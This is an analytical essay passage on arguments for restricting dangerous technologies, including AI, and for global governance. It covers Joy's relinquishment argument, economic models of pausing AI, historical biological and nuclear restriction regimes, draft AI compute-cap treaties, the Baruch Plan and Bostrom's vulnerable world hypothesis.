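Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means slowing dangerous work while speeding up work that protects people, so that the protection comes first. For instance, a vaccine should exist before anyone can make the pathogen. This approach gives up fewer of technology's benefits than other forms of restriction, but somebody has to decide which research is protective, and some research is both protective and dangerous. Methods that make an AI follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, which brings in money for building a more powerful one.

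### Bill Joy's argument

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He was worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large government laboratories, but knowledge alone might be enough to misuse these newer technologies. They could also produce things that copy themselves, and companies were developing them for profit.

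Joy argued for relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", after ruling out the alternatives. He thought that moving into space would leave most people behind, and that the danger might follow those who left. He also thought defensive shields could be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system for the whole biosphere, which Joy said might attack the biosphere itself. Joy accepted that relinquishment conflicts with a very old belief in the value of knowledge, but thought the belief had to give way if open research put everyone in danger of extinction.

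His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for any other country. These weapons took enormous effort to invent but were easy for others to copy, so the United States was safer not inventing them. This is the best part of the essay because the argument rests on self-interest and doesn't require trusting a rival. It applies to AI to the extent that other countries can steal or imitate American models, but it fails if the first country to build a very powerful system gains a permanent lead.

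Joy also wanted people to act early. The atomic bomb project lost its original purpose when Germany surrendered in 1945, but the first test was close and the scientists carried on.

He admitted that checking compliance would be hard. Genetics and computing can't be divided into civilian and military work as easily as nuclear technology can. Inspections would have to be similar to those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and they would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would also have to report colleagues who broke the rules.

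Critics attacked this practical side first. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted on the student web page *Suggested Solutions*, thought that only a totalitarian system could make people give up technology in general. Joy wasn't proposing to give up technology in general, and the United States gave up biological weapons without becoming a dictatorship. Kurzweil's objection gets stronger as more people become able to do the forbidden work, since somebody would have to watch all of them.

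### The general argument

Joy's reasoning, and most later arguments for restriction, can be put as four premises:

1. The technology could cause human extinction.
2. Developing it more slowly, or not at all, would lower that risk.
3. A restriction can be made to hold.
4. The costs of the restriction are worth bearing.

All four have to be true of the same technology and the same form of restriction. Someone can consistently accept them for mirror bacteria but not for AI, or for a ten-year moratorium on AI but not for a permanent ban.

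### Is the danger likely enough?

The bare possibility that a technology will cause extinction is a weak reason to restrict it. People can imagine extinction coming from almost any powerful technology, so this standard would justify restricting nearly all of them. Forecasters also have a poor record. In their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recall that in the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse.

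Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2000 he thought the breakthrough leading to molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years. More than 26 years later nobody has built one, so giving up nanotechnology then would have stopped a lot of useful research and prevented nothing so far. His other main forecast, that computing power would reach a human level by about 2030, looks much better.

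The first premise therefore needs a probability, and people disagree about how high it should be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and many others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people, so a government that held AI to the same standard as a reactor would already have intervened.

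This argument is convincing to anyone who puts the risk near 10%, as the median AI researcher did in the latest large survey, though the question also covered permanent disempowerment. It is less convincing at 0.01%. In a population of eight billion, that risk still means about 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify spending a lot on safety, but not obviously a worldwide halt.

### Does slowing down make anyone safer?

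A pause might only postpone the disaster. It might also make the disaster worse if the means of building dangerous systems pile up while nobody is allowed to use them (an "overhang"), or if only the careful developers stop. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists both worries about a moratorium on conscious machines, and adds that the work could go underground, where safety standards would be lower.

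The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows when a delay helps. His model contains two kinds of danger:

- **State hazard** comes from having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up every month.
- **Step hazard** comes from training a stronger model. It builds up with each gain in capability, however fast or slow the gain is.

Slowing down adds months of state hazard and, by itself, leaves step hazard unchanged. In this model, a delay with no safety research therefore raises the total risk. The second premise is true only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer.

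How much they would learn is unknown. Nobody has measured the numbers Gan needs, so he takes them from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe on the way. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, which need not mean extinction. The regulator wants to keep the danger to roughly 1% a month and the delay to no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake.

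Without protection, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous. Removing that excess takes about 5.8 halvings of the danger. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 for development and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

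A laboratory that is productive enough can do the safety research first and still develop AI on the original schedule. In one version of this policy, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% even at the lowest productivity at which the policy works, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This is a good trade-off if the inputs behind these estimates are reliable.

Gan's model also gives an estimate of the overhang. Suppose a laboratory stops for a year and then returns to its usual share of computing power, instead of keeping to the original schedule. Computing power has quadrupled in the meantime. If that doubles the speed of research, as in Gan's example, the 18 months of development shrink to about 11, so the year-long pause delays the final system by only about five months. A regulator can prevent this by keeping limits in place after the pause, or by stopping the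 stock of computing power from growing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a moratorium on making new AI chips, which rival states could easily verify.

The problem of less careful developers is harder to design away. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A pause by only the most careful developers could easily raise the risk. This objection counts against narrow restrictions and in favour of wide ones, so it puts more weight on the third premise. (States might also join out of self-interest, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues is possible under certain conditions.)

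### Can a restriction hold?

Governments and companies tend to want technologies powerful enough to be dangerous, so a sceptic will expect them to break any restriction that matters. Scientists and governments have tried to restrict several lines of biological research, with mixed results.

| Case | Restricted work | Who complied | How anyone checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some experiments that join DNA from different organisms | Every laboratory, as far as anyone knows | Nobody did; scientists relied on each other | Safety rules replaced it |
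| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | Most parties, apparently, but not the Soviet Union | No inspections | Still in force |
| Human reproductive cloning, since 1997 | Creating a cloned baby | Apparently everyone | National laws, no international inspection | Still holds |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Federal funding for work that could make three kinds of virus more dangerous | Federally funded laboratories | Funding agencies reviewed projects | Case-by-case review replaced it |
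| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Creating bacteria with reversed molecules | No laboratory is known to have made one | Nobody does, apart from funders | Too early to say |

#### Asilomar

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or genes from cancer-causing viruses. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory.

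In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded. Scientists broke the rules at least once. In 1977, a team in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH hadn't yet certified, and had to destroy the results. NIH began loosening the rules in the late 1970s, as the feared accidents hadn't happened.

The moratorium lasted only about seven months. The scientists had proposed it themselves and expected to go back to work soon, so they gave up little by obeying it.

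#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within two years set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

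Joy's "shining example" thus worked for the United States but failed as an agreement. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed the American renunciation either. Without inspections, neither side had a good way to reassure the other. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 189 parties to the convention and notes that none has ever used its right to withdraw. This does not show that the convention works, because the Soviet Union had no reason to leave a treaty it could break in secret.

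#### Human cloning

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. The United States never passed a federal ban, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby, but gave no evidence. The technical obstacles have shrunk since then, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

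The restriction on human cloning has held mainly because hardly anyone wants a cloned baby. Infertile couples have other options, and most cloned animal embryos die. Norms that nobody monitors can be broken. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, despite wide agreement among scientists that it was too early to try. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

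#### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading between mammals through the air. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with expert review of individual proposals.

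Officials and scientists have argued ever since about which experiments count. When Boston University researchers made a hybrid coronavirus in 2022, they said they didn't need NIH's permission because NIH hadn't directly paid for the work. The government announced a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, before that policy was fully in place, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy. None of these rules stopped a foreign government or a private funder from paying for the same experiments.

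#### Mirror bacteria

Some of the 38 scientists who called for a halt in *Science* in December 2024 had been working towards mirror life, and one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They wrote that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerges that it wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should refuse to pay for such work. They still supported research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Their proposal is the closest anyone has come to Joy's relinquishment, though it covers only one product within a field.

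#### What the successes share

Restrictions have held where few people could do the work, most of them supported the restriction, they lost little by obeying, and they could tell fairly easily what was forbidden. Conditions were the opposite in the Soviet programme, which had a strong military motive, state secrecy and no inspectors. Companies and armies want AI very much, so the success of the cloning ban is weak evidence that a restriction on AI would hold.

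The list is also biased, because an undiscovered violation looks just like compliance. In 1978, for example, most people would have thought the Biological Weapons Convention was working, although it was being secretly violated.

Nuclear arms control combines a strong motive to cheat with serious inspection, which none of the five cases does. Finke says the 1991 START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear forces, had sophisticated ways to verify compliance. The United States and Russia replaced it with new agreements for decades, until Russia suspended its part in the last one, New START, which has since expired. Inspection can evidently make rivals obey limits for a long time, though not necessarily for ever.

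AI is easier to inspect than biology in one important way, because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, whereas a small laboratory can grow a pathogen. I think this makes the third premise plausible for large AI training runs, though it will become doubtful once the chips are no longer scarce.

### Are the costs worth bearing?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

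One more year of AI brings growth worth g, as a share of a year's consumption. It costs δ × v(c), the chance of extinction times the value of a year of life, also measured in years of consumption. Society should therefore stop when the two are equal:

v(c) = g/δ

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Jones supposes, for illustration, that g is 10% and δ is 1%, so g/δ is 10. Since v is below this, society should start using the AI. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises, and society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

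How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how averse people are to risk, or equivalently how fast extra consumption loses its value.

- **With γ = 1**, v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. It has to rise by 4, so consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), about 33%.
- **With γ = 2**, v(c) = 7c − 1, where today's consumption counts as 1. It reaches 10 when c = 11/7, or about 1.57. This takes only 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

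A modest increase in risk aversion thus lowers the risk of extinction that society should accept from one in three to one in 25. The result is just as sensitive to the danger. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't start at either level of risk aversion.

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even infinite consumption isn't worth much risk. In a second version of the model, using the AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. With γ = 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% annual growth, and only up to 7.1% for infinite consumption.

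The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also improves health. If AI halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Anyone arguing for restriction on economic grounds therefore has to account for medical gains as well as point out that people are already rich.

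Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a view Parfit would have rejected. It also compares using AI with not using it, whereas a moratorium only delays the benefits. Jones notes that it may be best to wait for as long as waiting makes the technology safer. His figures are therefore a better test of the case for relinquishing AI than of the case for pausing it.

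#### The people who die waiting

Bostrom's (2026) central argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that delaying superintelligence would also lead to deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. Considering only the interests of people alive now, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to move quickly to a very capable system and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

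A rough calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how much people think a delay would lower the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, then delaying it by a year saves more existing people than die because of the delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 15% can easily justify the delay on these terms, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% can't.

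Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than it sounds. According to a note with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he set aside the impersonal view, which counts all the people who might ever live, and other important factors would matter to an overall judgement. On the impersonal view, a few years' delay matters very little compared with losing the whole future. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls this kind of argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's argument is about the interests of existing people, and Haggstrom is one of them, so the disagreement isn't only about whether to put people alive today ahead of future people.

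### What the AI proposals would forbid

#### A prohibition with two conditions

Under the 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, the ban on superintelligence would stay in place at least until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe to build and the public strongly supported building it. Read literally, the wording would let governments keep the ban even after both conditions were met.

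The statement doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how much public support is enough. A ban would have to work before a superintelligent system is trained, but the statement doesn't explain how a regulator could identify such a system by then. A one-sentence statement can reasonably omit these details, but a treaty would have to settle them.

#### The draft treaty

A cap on scale avoids having to predict what a system will be able to do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed one that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical size. Scher and colleagues' draft is the most detailed. It sets limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

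| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as it allows. People could keep using existing models, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

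Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster wouldn't be much use for exceeding it.

The treaty would also forbid some research, which its authors admit is normally a bad idea. They argue that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to about a third of the previous year's amount. After five years at that rate, a training run at the treaty's limit would match one that takes 243 times as many operations today. Eventually home computers would be dangerous, and policing them would mean inspecting people's homes, which they want to avoid. Inspectors would instead interview researchers and protect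 whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. If it called for an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council would decide by consensus, so as drafted either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The two would then have to rely on their own intelligence services, whose work the agreement explicitly protects.

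As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities used to build superintelligence, including those of countries that never joined, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Such an attack is plausible against a weak state, but it could start a nuclear war if the target were a nuclear power.

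The restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a record of solved alignment problems over several years, an expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues answer the objection that this surveillance invites authoritarian rule by arguing that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument is strong only if superintelligence is coming soon and somebody could control it. Scher and colleagues concede that no government is yet ready to sign.

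#### How an agreement would end

Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed states what must be achieved for the whole agreement to end. They mostly say how a country can leave early. For an AI agreement, he wants conditions for ending it that track the real danger, that everyone can check, that leave states enough sovereignty, and that have worked before. He ranks tracking the danger first.

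These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Waiting for a period without AI accidents is also simple, but an opponent of AI could cause one on purpose, and a lack of accidents under a cap doesn't prove that AI would be safe without it. Progress in safety research is the most accurate test, but experts don't agree on how to measure it.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would take effect immediately and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

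This is easier to sign than a treaty with no end date, but it gives a country that wants the limits gone a reason to reject every condition and wait. The draft treaty has the opposite weakness, because either the United States or China could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed.

Finke would also let a country leave after only four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose that period because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, and members should have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out any right to withdraw.

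## The case for global unification

A treaty binds only the countries that join it and stay in it. If one country builds a dangerous technology anyway, the others may be no safer for having given it up. Supporters of global unification therefore want an authority that every state must belong to and none can overrule, though they disagree about how much else it should control.

### Four kinds of authority

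| Form | What the central authority controls | What states keep |
|---|---|---|
| World state | Potentially everything | Whatever the centre leaves them |
| World federation with limited powers | A fixed list of matters, such as armies and weapons | Everything not on the list |
| Singleton | Whatever it needs to stay on top and settle the most serious conflicts | Anything from broad self-government to nothing |
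| Global agency for one technology | That technology, everywhere | Everything else |

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single decision-maker with the final say over the world, whatever the legal arrangements. A world state would be a singleton. A superpower that nobody dared to defy would also be one, even if every other country remained legally independent, and a sufficiently powerful AI might be one too.

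A global agency for a single technology, such as an agency that owns uranium mines, would be the smallest change. An objection to a government that can rewrite any country's laws may not apply to it.

### World government and the atomic bomb

Einstein had supported world government before 1945, and the bomb made the idea seem urgent. That autumn he wrote in the *Atlantic Monthly* that "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable" (quoted in Time's *Einstein on Politics*). He wanted the United States to give the secret of the bomb to a world government, not to the United Nations or the Soviet Union. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had just pointed out a problem with all such schemes in *The Atomic Issue* (1945). Most of the science was already public, so nobody could lock the secret away or hand it to an international commission.

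Einstein's main argument is that if sovereign states will always fight wars in the end, and the next great war might destroy civilisation, then states have to give up the power to fight. This argument doesn't depend on the secret. "Inevitable" is too strong for any particular century, because no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war in the 81 years since. But even a 1% chance of nuclear war each year would add up to about 63% over a century.

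Einstein expected any government to be "evil to some extent", according to a text in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, but thought a world government a much smaller evil than another war. He also thought people could choose only how a world government would come, because a series of wars would otherwise leave one power dominating the rest. In a 1947 passage reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he acknowledged that a world government could lead to a civil war, because he didn't want to let members secede.

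Bertrand Russell reached the same conclusion, telling the House of Lords in November 1945 that the world had to abolish war because making it rare was not enough. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* cites this speech as an early version of the argument that Bostrom later made about technology in general. Until the late 1940s, Russell also argued that the United States should use its monopoly of the atomic bomb to press the Soviet Union into an international authority, if necessary by threatening war.

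### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the American government proposed a global agency with authority over atomic energy, though it never proposed a world state. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out how such an agency could work. It is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who headed the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group of consultants.

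#### What the agency would own

The consultants didn't think inspection alone could work. A large reactor produces plutonium whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so an inspector at a national reactor would have to judge the owner's intentions. The consultants proposed making the dangerous activities illegal for everyone except an international Atomic Development Authority. Any uranium mine run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

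The chapter in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divides the work roughly as follows.

| The authority would own and run | States and companies could run, under licence |
|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mines, refineries and stockpiles | Small research reactors |
| Reactors and separation plants that could make bomb material | Reactors for making radioactive materials for industry and research |
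| Research on atomic explosives | Power stations of a safer design, some years later |

The authority would research explosives to learn before anyone else whether a new discovery had made some harmless activity dangerous. It would lease "denatured" fuel, which is harder to turn into a bomb, to the licensed reactors. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that no government would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

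Under this arrangement, a government would have found it very hard to build a bomb in total secrecy. It would have needed its own mine, its own refinery, and either a reactor or a separation plant, all of which would have been illegal. The consultants accepted that some risk of evasion would remain, but asked whether that risk was worse than leaving every country free to arm.

#### Punishment

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, with a new emphasis on punishment. His speech, which is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five violations:

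1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
2. possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
3. seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed
4. wilfully interfering with the authority's work
5. running a dangerous project without a licence

Baruch left the exact penalties to the treaty, but wanted them to be serious, immediate and certain. He suggested that individuals could also stand trial, as German leaders were doing at Nuremberg. He insisted that no country be allowed to use its veto to protect a violator. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block a punishment. Baruch thought there would be no time for such a dispute, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

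The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. It would also share its knowledge in stages.

#### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out the controls. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he called the American plan one-sided and said it would preserve a monopoly. He also refused to give up the veto, arguing that abandoning the rule that the great powers must agree meant assuming from the start that they would be the violators.

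Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American sequence of steps would have let foreign staff survey and mine Soviet territory while only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union was building a bomb, and its sequence would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check for one. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Washington also saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe while the US army was shrinking.

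Better drafting might not have helped. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Stalin agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent international control of atomic energy, but the change may have been tactical, because one of the delegation's scientific advisers had warned that Soviet diplomats looked as if they opposed all verification. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't either.

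At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Abolishing the veto would also have solved less than Baruch hoped. A vote can authorise the punishment of a great power, but carrying it out against a country as strong as the Soviet Union could have meant a world war.

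### The world federalists

Private citizens asked for much more than Baruch did. In October 1945 Einstein joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. Emery Reves gave the movement a theory in his bestseller *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), arguing that wars break out between groups with no law above them. Cities and dukedoms had stopped fighting each other when they came under a common government, and he expected nations to do the same.

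Several American groups merged in 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which had almost 50,000 members two years later. The group wanted a world federation with only enough power to prevent war. A committee at the University of Chicago, which published a draft world constitution in 1948, wanted one that would also pursue social justice. The more limited federation looked more achievable, but people in poor countries had less reason to join it, since it would keep the peace but change nothing else.

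In 1949 more than 100 members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution that would have made world federation a basic aim of American foreign policy. Congress never adopted it, and the movement shrank quickly after that.

The movement for world government declined mainly because of the Cold War. In 1947 four leading Soviet scientists wrote an open letter to Einstein calling world government a cover for American domination, while American anti-communists attacked the federalists as disloyal. After the Korean War began in 1950, few Americans could imagine sharing a government with Moscow. Several state legislatures withdrew their support, and Cord Meyer, the first president of the United World Federalists, joined the CIA in 1951.

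People who still feared the bomb turned to more modest aims, such as a ban on nuclear tests. Even the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 did not demand a world government. The federalists were still active in the 1990s, when they helped lead the campaign for the International Criminal Court, which can try individuals for war crimes. The court has no police, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

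The movement's decline is weak evidence against its argument. Americans lost hope of agreement with the Soviet Union, but nobody had shown that sovereign states could survive indefinitely with nuclear weapons.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The federalists argued from one weapon. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper of 2019, argues from invention in general. His reasoning has five steps:

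1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. People can draw a ball, but they can't put it back.
2. The urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.
3. A black ball would be so destructive because today's world has weak policing, weak global governance and people with all sorts of motives. Bostrom calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition".
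4. Restricting technology, or changing what people want, can't reliably prevent the disaster.
5. Extremely effective policing and global governance could.

The hypothesis itself covers only the second and third steps. It states that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the semi-anarchic condition.

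"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That many deaths would be a global catastrophe but far short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thinks such a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic measures. Somebody who cares only about extinction needs a stricter version of the hypothesis, which Bostrom mentions but doesn't develop.

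#### A bomb made of glass and metal

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed physics departments, the banned researchers would have wondered why, some would have worked it out, and foreigners would have made the discovery for themselves. Even if the government had confiscated glass and batteries, it could not have collected every shard, and before long someone would have destroyed a city.

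Only a tiny minority would want to do that. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than about 8,000 people worldwide. Humanity escaped this fate because of a fact of physics, which Bostrom considers luck rather than wisdom.

#### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
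|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes", the glass-and-metal bomb |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating technology | "Safe first strike", in which whoever launches first destroys the enemy's missiles and survives |
| 2b | A great many people each do slight harm, and the total is devastating | "Worse global warming", in which the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C |
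| 0 | People who act in good faith miss a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment turns the Earth into another form of matter |

Two nuclear tests show how a Type-0 disaster could happen. Before the first explosion in 1945, the Manhattan Project's physicists calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the designers calculated a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons because one form of lithium contributed far more energy than they expected. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about igniting the atmosphere.

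A race to build superintelligent AI could be Type 2a. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone who would take more risks.

#### Why restriction isn't enough

Stopping all invention would require halting nearly all creative work everywhere, and Bostrom thinks the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He still supports differential technological development, which could mean slowing research on enriching uranium with lasers. But this works only when people can guess whether a technology will be dangerous before they invent it, and if no adequate defence ever arrives, it only delays the danger.

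Changing people's motives would help even less with Type 1. Suppose a programme of education and psychiatry halved the apocalyptic residual. That would prevent a disaster only if the number of attackers needed to cause one lay between the old total and the new one. Nobody knows that number even roughly, so Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the group covers only about 0.3 of a power of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). The risk therefore falls by about 10% if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten and by about 5% if it spans six, which matches Bostrom's figures.

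#### Policing and governance

Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world income.

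Policing within countries can't stop a government that wants to strike first, so Type-2a dangers require global governance. Type-2b dangers do too, since a state can refuse to regulate its own polluters. Some Type-1 dangers require both policing within countries and global governance. If one person with a home laboratory could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refused surveillance to protect privacy would endanger everyone, and other countries would have to make it comply.

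Neither measure alone does much against Type 0. By Bostrom's definition, well-coordinated decision-makers would still have gone ahead with the experiment, because they would have believed it was safe.

Global unification also overlaps with restriction, because a world authority would protect people largely by banning things, including some research and the sale of some equipment. It would add the power to enforce those bans everywhere, so Bostrom's argument amounts to saying that restrictions can't be relied on without such enforcement.

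#### What Bostrom recommends

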